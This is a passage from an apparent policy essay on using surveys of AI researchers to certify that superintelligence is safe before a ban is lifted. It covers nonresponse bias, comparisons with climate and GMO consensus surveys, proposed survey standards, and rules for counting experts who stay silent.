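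About 69 percent of the scientists invited to Doran and Zimmerman's 2009 survey never answered. They called their response rate typical of web surveys, much as AI Impacts does for its own surveys. Without assumptions about the scientists who didn't answer, the share of all those invited who saw a human influence on the climate could have been anywhere from 25 to 94 percent. If the field had needed to reach 75 percent, the survey would not have proved that it did. The true figure would have been below 75 percent if scientists who saw a human influence were only about 1.5 times as likely to reply as the others.

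The specialists' result is more robust. Since 75 of 77 agreed, those who agreed would have had to be about 12 times as likely to reply as those who didn't. Allowing for chance in such a small group lowers that ratio to about 3, which is still a large difference for a two-minute survey that put no one's job at risk.

The 2014 survey also shows how undecided respondents can affect a result. The 66 percent counts everyone, including respondents who said they didn't know or that the share of warming was unknown. Leaving those people out raises the figure to about 85 percent (the 90 percent for specialists also leaves them out). With a 75 percent threshold, the result would have depended on whether they were counted. José Duarte, a social psychologist, objected in a published comment that the list also included people who study the effects of climate change or ways to reduce emissions, and who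 have no special knowledge of its causes. Verheggen's team had reported the results by level of expertise, so readers could at least see that agreement was higher among people who had published more.

### Why the climate finding was accepted anyway

Researchers have also studied the scientific consensus on human-caused warming by reviewing published papers, which does not depend on survey responses, and they reached the same answer as the surveys. In 2004 the historian Naomi Oreskes read 928 abstracts of papers on climate change and found none that rejected the consensus. In 2013 John Cook and colleagues reviewed 11,944 abstracts. Two thirds took no position on the cause of warming, and 97 percent of the rest endorsed human causes. In 2021 Mark Lynas and colleagues reported that four papers were sceptical in a random sample of 3,000 published since 2012.

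Literature counts also have a nonresponse problem. Without assumptions about the abstracts that took no position, the share of the papers Cook's team reviewed that endorsed human causes could have been anywhere from about 33 to 99 percent. The team explained that scientists don't restate what everyone in the field already accepts. To check its readings, the team asked authors to rate their own papers. Only 14 percent responded, but many whose abstracts had taken no position said that the full paper endorsed human causes. Among the papers that their authors rated as taking a position, 97 percent endorsed human causes.

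Formal assessments are a third method. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors review the published evidence for governments, concluded in 2013 that it was "extremely likely" that humans had caused most of the warming since 1950. In 2021 it called human influence on the warming "unequivocal". Its authors based both conclusions on measurements and models rather than a count of opinions.

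The agreement between these methods is persuasive because each tends to go wrong for different reasons. A literature count includes scientists who ignore surveys but publish papers. Critics of the counts argue that journals reject sceptical papers, which would also affect the assessments, but a sceptic whose papers journals reject can still answer a survey if he is on its list. All three methods would be wrong only if something discouraged sceptics from answering surveys, kept their papers out of journals and skewed the assessments. A strong orthodoxy could do all three, but this explanation assumes much more than a low response rate does, and it would still have to account for the temperature record.

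### The survey on genetically modified food

The Pew Research Center surveyed members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a general scientific society, in September and October 2014. Pew invited about 20,000 members and 3,748 answered, a response rate of 19 percent. Among respondents, 88 percent said that genetically modified food was safe to eat, compared with 37 percent of American adults. Supporters of the technology have since cited the result as proof of a consensus.

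The AAAS survey is weaker evidence than the climate surveys of specialists. AAAS members work in every field, so most respondents had never studied food safety. Depending on how nonrespondents would have answered, the share of members who thought the food safe could be anywhere from 16 to 98 percent. If those members were more than about 2.4 times as likely to respond as other members, the true share would fall below a 75 percent threshold.

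In 2013 the European Network of Scientists for Social and Environmental Responsibility published a statement titled "No scientific consensus on GMO safety", which about 300 researchers eventually signed and a journal printed in 2015. The signatories argued mainly that the research was contradictory or inconclusive, that too few studies had followed people who ate the food, and that regulators had to judge each product separately. Like any open letter, the statement can't show what share of the relevant scientists agree.

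As with climate, reviews of the evidence gave the survey result more weight. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies examined more than 900 publications and found no substantiated evidence that the genetically engineered crops then on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones. Its conclusion covered only those crops, and it recommended judging new varieties by their characteristics and possible hazards, which is close to the dissenters' demand for separate judgments. Pew had asked whether the food was generally safe, and a scientist could say yes based on the crops already on sale, without vouching for every crop a company might make. Researchers asked whether superintelligence "will be done safely" would have to judge systems that nobody has made.

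### What AI lacks

The climate surveys summarised a mature literature. By 2009 scientists had measured the warming for decades, published thousands of papers on its causes and reviewed them in four international assessments. The surveys mainly served to inform the public of what the specialists had concluded, and anyone who distrusted the response rate could read the papers.

No such literature exists on operating a superintelligence, because nobody has operated one. Researchers have published a great deal on controlling current AI systems, and a literature count could show whether a particular method works on them. But papers about weaker systems can't settle whether it would still work on a system much more capable than its makers, which is the question a certification survey would need to answer. AI's nearest equivalent to the climate panel is the *International AI Safety Report*, which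 Yoshua Bengio chairs. Its 2025 edition reported that experts disagreed widely about how likely humans were to lose control of AI.

Suppose 97 percent of the AI researchers who answered a certification survey said that superintelligence would be safe. If a critic objected that the doubters had not responded, the organisers would have no independent body of evidence to cite and could answer only with the survey's own data. A response rate that did little harm to the climate finding could therefore discredit the certification.

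Independent evidence could accumulate during a ban, such as the record of solved alignment problems that the model treaty's drafters mention. Reviewers could check such a record without asking anyone's opinion, and if it supported the survey's result, nonresponse would matter less. But the record would come from systems that the ban allowed, so researchers would still disagree about how much it proves about forbidden systems.

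## Minimum standards for a survey that could help lift the ban

A certification survey would have to convince people who dislike its result. Statistical agencies, courts and AAPOR didn't write their standards for a survey whose respondents stand to gain or lose from the result, so several of the requirements below are inferences from the arithmetic and cases in the earlier sections.

| Requirement | Minimum | Basis |
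| --- | --- | --- |
| Population and groups named in the law or treaty | Before anyone drafts a questionnaire | Courts and OMB expect a defined population; putting it in law is inference |
| Audited frame | 95% of the population listed, at most 1% of names wrong | OMB's line for coverage is 85%; the stricter figures are inference |
| Probability sample | About 1,000 invitations per group | OMB for the method; the size follows from the margin-of-error formula |
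| Verified identity | Every respondent | Inference |
| Independent fielding body, overseen by both sides | Both sides approve the design | A jointly designed survey in a New York court case; the rest is inference |
| Preregistered question and analysis | Public before the first invitation | Common academic practice |
| Two-phase follow-up | 70% of the subsample answers | OMB for the method, NCES for the figure |
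| Results by group | At least half of each group says "safe" | Reporting by group is common; the floor is inference |
| Data open to reanalysis | Anonymised answers, code and counts of who did not answer | AAPOR for the counts; academic practice for the rest |
| Repeat before any decision | A fresh sample 6 to 12 months later | Inference |

### The population, the list and the question

The best time to define "expert" is when governments adopt the ban, because nobody knows then which definition will favour which side ten years later. Whoever defines it after the ban begins can steer the survey's result. The law should contain a rule, such as counting everyone who has published at certain venues or held a technical post at a regulated laboratory in the past three years, because a fixed list of names would soon be out of date.

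Auditors can check the list for wrong names by drawing 300 entries at random and tracing each person by hand. If all 300 are correct, the auditors can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 percent of the whole list is wrong (3 divided by 300). This check would almost certainly have caught the problem in ESPAI's 2024 round, in which 23 percent of the replies came from people invited by mistake.

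Auditors need a second source of names to find out who is missing from the list. They could collect names from computer security conferences and company technical reports, and count how many are already listed. OMB's 85 percent coverage threshold would be too low here. If the people left out are 40 percentage points less likely to say "safe", as in the earlier example about laboratory staff, missing 15 percent of the population shifts the result by 6 points, and missing 5 percent shifts it by 2.

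Inviting 1,000 people per group keeps each group's margin of sampling error to about 3 percentage points if nearly everyone answers. Beyond 1,000, money is better spent following up with people who haven't answered than inviting more people.

The organisers also have to publish the question in advance, because small changes in wording can change experts' answers a lot. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. Although the two questions describe nearly the same event, the 2023 respondents gave the first a 50% chance of happening by 2047 and the second a 50% chance by 2116. The survey also produced different dates depending on whether respondents were asked for a year or a probability. An organiser who could choose the wording after seeing the answers could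 therefore choose the result. A sensible safeguard is to give each of two wordings to a random half of the sample and require a pass on both, though the margin of error for each half would be wider.

The question also needs a definition of superintelligence. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 5.9 percent of respondents in the Cybernews poll of 103 researchers thought superintelligence already existed, although the definition described a system considerably better than the best human experts in a wide range of fields. Two respondents who both say "safe" may also have ruled out different dangers. When *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked its panel to pick three areas of greatest concern from 24, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8 percent. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns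 but twentieth for severity among those who rated it as specialists.

The preregistered plan must cover publication as well as analysis. Palisade Research recorded 22 interviews with laboratory staff and had published 12 of them when SMARTmania described the series. There is no reason to suspect impropriety, but a reader can't tell whether the other ten people held the same views. A survey body should have to publish every round it starts, including those it abandons.

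### Who runs the survey, and how often

AI Impacts designed, ran and analysed ESPAI itself. The 2023 round received money from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also fund work on reducing AI risk. AI Impacts says it has little reason to please funders because money for such surveys has been easy to find, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing nonresponse bias and then introduce bias to please a funder. That is a fair answer for a research project, but a company that lost a certification vote would still argue that the funding had biased the result, and so would a campaign group if the companies had paid for the survey.

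Pew came closer to what certification needs. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2025), the research firm SSRS conducted Pew's expert survey, and three outside advisers commented on the sample design, the questionnaire and a draft of the report. But Pew kept sole responsibility, and it chose the advisers for their knowledge of AI. For certification, half of the overseers should support the ban and half should oppose it, and both halves should have to approve the list of experts, the question and the rules for discarding answers before any invitations go out. Neither half should see running totals, because a campaign that knew it was losing could call for a boycott halfway through.

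The fielding body should also run the identity checks described earlier and give analysts the answers without the names.

Open data lets outsiders find mistakes. The 2023 ESPAI data and questions are public, and AI Impacts now lists a reanalysis of that round with open-source code. Outside scrutiny can catch errors like the misworded figure that the Forecasting Research Institute corrected after a critic objected. A certification survey would have to withhold some details, because a record such as "security researcher, company X, voted no" might identify one person. Analysts nominated by each side could work with the full data in a secure setting while everyone else used a less detailed version.

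The case for repeating the survey is that opinion moves quickly. Portfolio reports that the median probability of human extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 5 percent to 10 percent in the year before ESPAI's 2024 round. The average rose only from about 16 to 18 percent. A fairly small shift in opinion can move a median from one round number to the next, which is a good reason to base the legal threshold on a share of experts. The data were also more than 18 months old when the results appeared, so a treaty could let any result expire after a year.

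Repeating the survey protects against chance and against temporary shifts in opinion. If chance alone would wrongly pass one survey 5 percent of the time, it would wrongly pass both of two independent surveys 0.25 percent of the time. Repetition does not correct nonresponse bias, since the same people are likely not to respond both times.

### The response rate that a pass requires

Suppose the law requires agreement of t among all the experts on the list, a share r of them answer, and a share s of those who answer say "safe". The worst-case calculation, which counts every silent expert as a doubter, then gives a rule for passing:

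r ≥ t / s

If 80 percent of the people on the list must answer "safe", and 95 percent of those who respond do, the response rate has to be at least 84.2 percent. On a list of 1,000 people, that means 842 answers, of which 800 are "safe".

Sampling error raises the thresholds slightly when the organisers invite a sample. With 1,000 invitations the margin of error is 2.5 points, so agreement has to reach 82.5 percent and the response rate 87 percent. In a two-phase design, the weighted response rate has to meet the threshold. If 15 percent answer the first email, about 81 percent of the follow-up subsample must answer to reach 84 percent overall, before any allowance for sampling error.

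A milder rule would limit k, the response rate of believers (researchers who think superintelligence will be safe) divided by the response rate of everyone else. The table shows the lowest true agreement consistent with each limit.

| Respondents who say "safe" | Response rate needed if all silent experts are doubters | Lowest true agreement if k is at most 2 | Lowest true agreement if k is at most 3 |
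| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 84% | 90% | 86% |
| 90% | 89% | 82% | 75% |
| 85% | 94% | 74% | 65% |
| 80% | 100% | 67% | 57% |

With a limit of k = 3, a survey that finds 95 percent agreement meets the 80 percent threshold, and it would still pass with any k up to 4.75. The calculation doesn't use the response rate, so a survey that 15 percent of people answered would pass as easily as one that 70 percent answered.

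That is too lenient, because the same limit means very different things at different response rates. At a 15 percent response rate, a k of 3 means that 85 percent of nonrespondents agree that superintelligence will be safe. At a 70 percent response rate, it means that 66 percent of a much smaller group agree. The treaty could therefore pair a limit of 3 with a minimum weighted response rate of 70 percent. The limit of 3 is a judgment, and it would cover the earlier combination of an employer drive and a partial boycott, but not a boycott that nearly all doubters joined.

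### Silence as a political tactic

Any rule for counting nonrespondents gives someone a reason to encourage nonresponse. The next table applies four rules to three cases, each with a list of 1,000 experts and an 80 percent threshold. In the first, 860 experts are believers, 140 are doubters, and 10 percent of each group is too busy to answer. In the second, the split is the same, but all 140 doubters boycott the survey. In the third, 700 are believers, and 90 percent of them answer, but only half of the 300 doubters do.

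| Rule | 86% agree, a tenth of each side silent | 86% agree, doubters boycott | 70% agree, doubters answer less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silence counts as "no" | Fails (77%) | Fails (77%) | Fails (63%) |
| Silence is ignored | Passes (86%) | Passes (100%) | Passes (81%) |
| Silence is ignored if 80% answer | Passes | Fails, 77% answered | Fails, 78% answered |
| Limit of 3 on k, and 70% answer | Fails | Passes | Fails |

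The three cases should pass, pass and fail, but no rule produces all three results. If silence is counted as "no", opponents can block a pass by not responding, without having to give or defend an answer, and people who agree but are too busy to respond add to the "no" count. If silence is ignored, the side that responds wins, and the ban ends in the third case even though only 70 percent agree.

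One flaw of a minimum response rate is that a doubter who answers honestly helps the other side reach it. In the first case the survey passes because the doubters took part, and in the second they block it by not taking part. The minimum also doesn't catch all wrong results. If 95 percent of the believers in the third case had answered, the response rate would have been 81.5 percent and the survey would have passed.

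Referendums also have problems with nonresponse and sampling frames. In Italy, voters can repeal a law only if more than half of the electorate takes part. In 2005, Catholic leaders urged people to stay at home for a vote on loosening the restrictions on fertility treatment. Only about 26 percent voted, and the law survived although large majorities of those voters wanted to change it. Scotland's 1979 devolution referendum required 40 percent of the whole electorate to vote "yes", so not voting in effect counted as "no". "Yes" won 51.6 percent of the votes but only 33 percent of the electorate, so devolution failed. Campaigners complained that the electoral register still included dead people, a frame error that raises the number of "yes" votes needed. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, recommends against both kinds of quorum.

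Its advice doesn't transfer directly to a survey. The people who vote in a referendum decide the result for everyone, whereas a certification survey is meant to measure what a whole group believes, including the members who don't respond. Survey organisers, unlike election officials, can also follow up with a random sample of nonrespondents and pay them to give their views.

Survey organizers can make principled refusal visible by including the answer "I object to settling this by survey", counted as an answer but not as agreement. Someone like Hubert Dreyfus could then refuse the question on the record. Once objectors have this option, most remaining nonrespondents are likely to be busy people, whom a follow-up can reach. Opponents who still boycott the survey can be counted as doubters without much unfairness, since they would have voted that way.

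Counting silence as "no" (the t / s rule) is the only one of the four rules that can't wrongly end the ban, provided the list is complete and people answer honestly. The limit on k can fail. Suppose all 700 believers in the third case answer but only 30 of the 300 doubters do. The response rate is 73 percent, and 96 percent of respondents say "safe". With a k of 3, the formula gives 89 percent agreement, but the real k is 10 and real agreement is 70 percent. People whose main fear is a wrongly lifted ban will therefore want the t / s rule. The limit on k makes sense only if both sides have agreed to take part.

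### How existing surveys score

AI Impacts and Pew designed their surveys to describe opinion, and neither has claimed that its results could certify anything. Comparing the surveys with the specification shows how much of it ordinary good practice already meets. "Unclear" means that neither AI Impacts' front page nor Portfolio's article settles the point.

| Requirement | ESPAI 2023 | ESPAI 2024 | Pew 2024 |
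| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Population set in advance | Authors at six venues | Authors at six venues | US authors and presenters at 21 conferences |
| Audited frame | Working addresses for 85% of names | 23% of replies came from people invited by mistake | Addresses for 95% of names |
| Probability sample | Yes, everyone with an address | Yes, everyone with an address | Yes, everyone with an address |
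| Verified identity | Private link | Private link, wrong people removed afterwards | Two screening questions |
| Independent fielding, opposed overseers | No | No | Outside firm and three advisers |
| Preregistered analysis | Yes | Unclear | Not mentioned in its methodology |
| Two-phase follow-up | No, but compared traits of 589 nonrespondents | No, but invited reasons for declining | No |
| Results by group | Yes, though not for frontier laboratories | Unclear | Profile of respondents by sector and other traits |
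| Open data | Yes | Unclear | Not mentioned in its methodology |
| Repeat | Part of a series | Part of a series | One round |
| Response rate (84% needed) | 15% | 10% | about 13% |

ESPAI's 2023 round does well on everything that costs care and little money. All three surveys fail on response by a wide margin.

Pew's 13 percent response rate comes from 1,013 eligible answers to 7,933 invitations. Pew says the results represent only the views of the experts who responded, and it doesn't weight them because nobody has reliable figures on the makeup of the whole population. Its 3.1-point margin of sampling error is correct for a random sample of that size but doesn't cover the 87 percent who didn't respond.

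The Pew survey also shows how hard it is to get answers without weakening the design. An early launch to 600 people produced very few completed questionnaires. Pew then waited for the academic year to start, rewrote the invitation to stress the topic, and adopted a $25 gift card after testing it on a random half of 400 people. Unlike AI Impacts' vague invitation, one that stresses the topic probably attracts people who already care about it.

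The Cybernews poll would fail the first requirement. Playtech describes the participants only as people who had published or contributed to papers on AI, including papers that had not been peer reviewed, so the poll has no response rate to assess.

### Whether anyone could meet the standard

No survey of AI researchers has come close to an 84 percent response rate. The way to reach one is to survey fewer people and get their consent first. Governments could turn the standing panel described earlier into a register of, say, 500 experts who agree to answer every question for a fee. With an 80 percent threshold, 400 of them would have to say "safe", and the other 100 could disagree or not reply. Surveys of small specialist groups have had response rates this high, such as the polygraph survey, which about 90 percent answered.

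A register can also hide nonresponse, because the response rate among its members leaves out everyone who declined to join or dropped out. In August 2024, 5,410 of the 5,961 members of Pew's panel of American adults who received a questionnaire completed it, a response rate of 91 percent. After counting the people who had refused to join the panel or had dropped out, Pew puts the cumulative rate at 3 percent. By the same reckoning, if only 60 percent of randomly chosen experts agreed to join a register, no survey of its members could reach a cumulative rate of 84 percent.

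Governments could avoid this by defining the register as the population in the treaty. Nonresponse would then be small, and the dispute would be over who gets a place. The register would resemble the council of experts that Finke suggests, but would be larger and harder to pack. Drawing members by lot from an audited list and publishing how many people declined would each keep some of the link to the wider field. Recruitment should happen when the ban starts, before there is any safety evidence for people to have opinions about. A member who ignores routine questionnaires could be replaced by another person drawn by lot, but only while no certification vote is pending, so that the organisers can't use the rule to replace awkward members.

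Paying experts may not be enough to fill such a register. Pew paid $100 for an interview of about half an hour, and 57 percent of the experts who completed its survey said they would do one. Those who agreed were only about 7 percent of everyone Pew invited.

### Whether the standard makes the ban permanent

Opponents could object that a test this strict amounts to a permanent ban. Some people openly want one. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in 2026 would prohibit superintelligence permanently, with no condition for lifting the prohibition. The 68 percent in the title comes from a Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters. The poll question combined the prohibition with a temporary pause on advanced AI, so the result can't show how many wanted the permanent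 part. The Statement on Superintelligence, by contrast, allows for its ban to be lifted, so a test that nobody could pass would contradict it.

The objection has some force. In the first case of the table on silence, 86 percent of experts agree, but the ban stays because a tenth of them were too busy to respond. Organisers can reduce this risk by following up more persistently with members who haven't responded and by holding surveys on a fixed schedule, so that another survey follows a failed one within a year or two. The law should also describe a failure as "agreement not shown", since a failed survey is not evidence that superintelligence is dangerous.

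Reversing the burden of proof would not solve the problem of nonresponse. Suppose the ban lapsed unless a survey proved that at least 20 percent of experts had doubts, and nonrespondents counted as having none. Then the same experts who were too busy to answer would end the ban. The choice of rule therefore depends on whether it is worse to lift the ban wrongly or to keep it wrongly, and Ball and the model treaty's drafters disagree about that for reasons statistics cannot settle. Legislatures can still repeal a ban whatever a survey finds, so a strict test limits only the claim that scientists agree.

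### Opinion as a companion to proof

The most serious objection is that a system can be unsafe even if experts think it is safe. ESPAI's organisers would largely accept this. Grace and colleagues write that experts' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth", and note that respondents' answers to many questions varied so much that only a limited number can be close to right. Averaging many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate if the errors are independent, but researchers who read the same papers and use the same models may all miss the same flaw.

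A survey should follow the technical evidence, not replace it. A review body would first publish a dossier on a specific method and system, including failed tests. The survey would then ask whether the dossier shows that this system can be operated safely. Lifting the ban would require both a favourable review and a pass in the survey. This is a better question than whether superintelligence "will be safe", because respondents can check the dossier. Reading it would take longer than the sixteen minutes ESPAI took, which is another reason to use a paid register of respondents.

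The survey is still useful alongside the dossier because it guards against a captured or careless review panel. A few dozen appointees are easier to influence than 500 people drawn by lot. The form should also ask everyone who doubts the dossier to name the flaw, and the review body should have to answer each objection publicly before the repeat survey. One correct objection should stop the process, even if the other 499 respondents said "safe".

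Experts would need to settle beforehand what the dossier must contain, and a drafting process suits that better than a poll. For *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the organisers sent a text to a steering committee that included Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and to all the participants in a conference. They then revised it over several rounds of comments to set out points of broad agreement. Participants included people from AI developers, governments and universities. The result is a list of research priorities that those people could accept. It is unsuitable as a test of consensus because it doesn't count how many had reservations or would have declined an invitation, but a similar process could produce the list of evidence on which experts on a register later vote.
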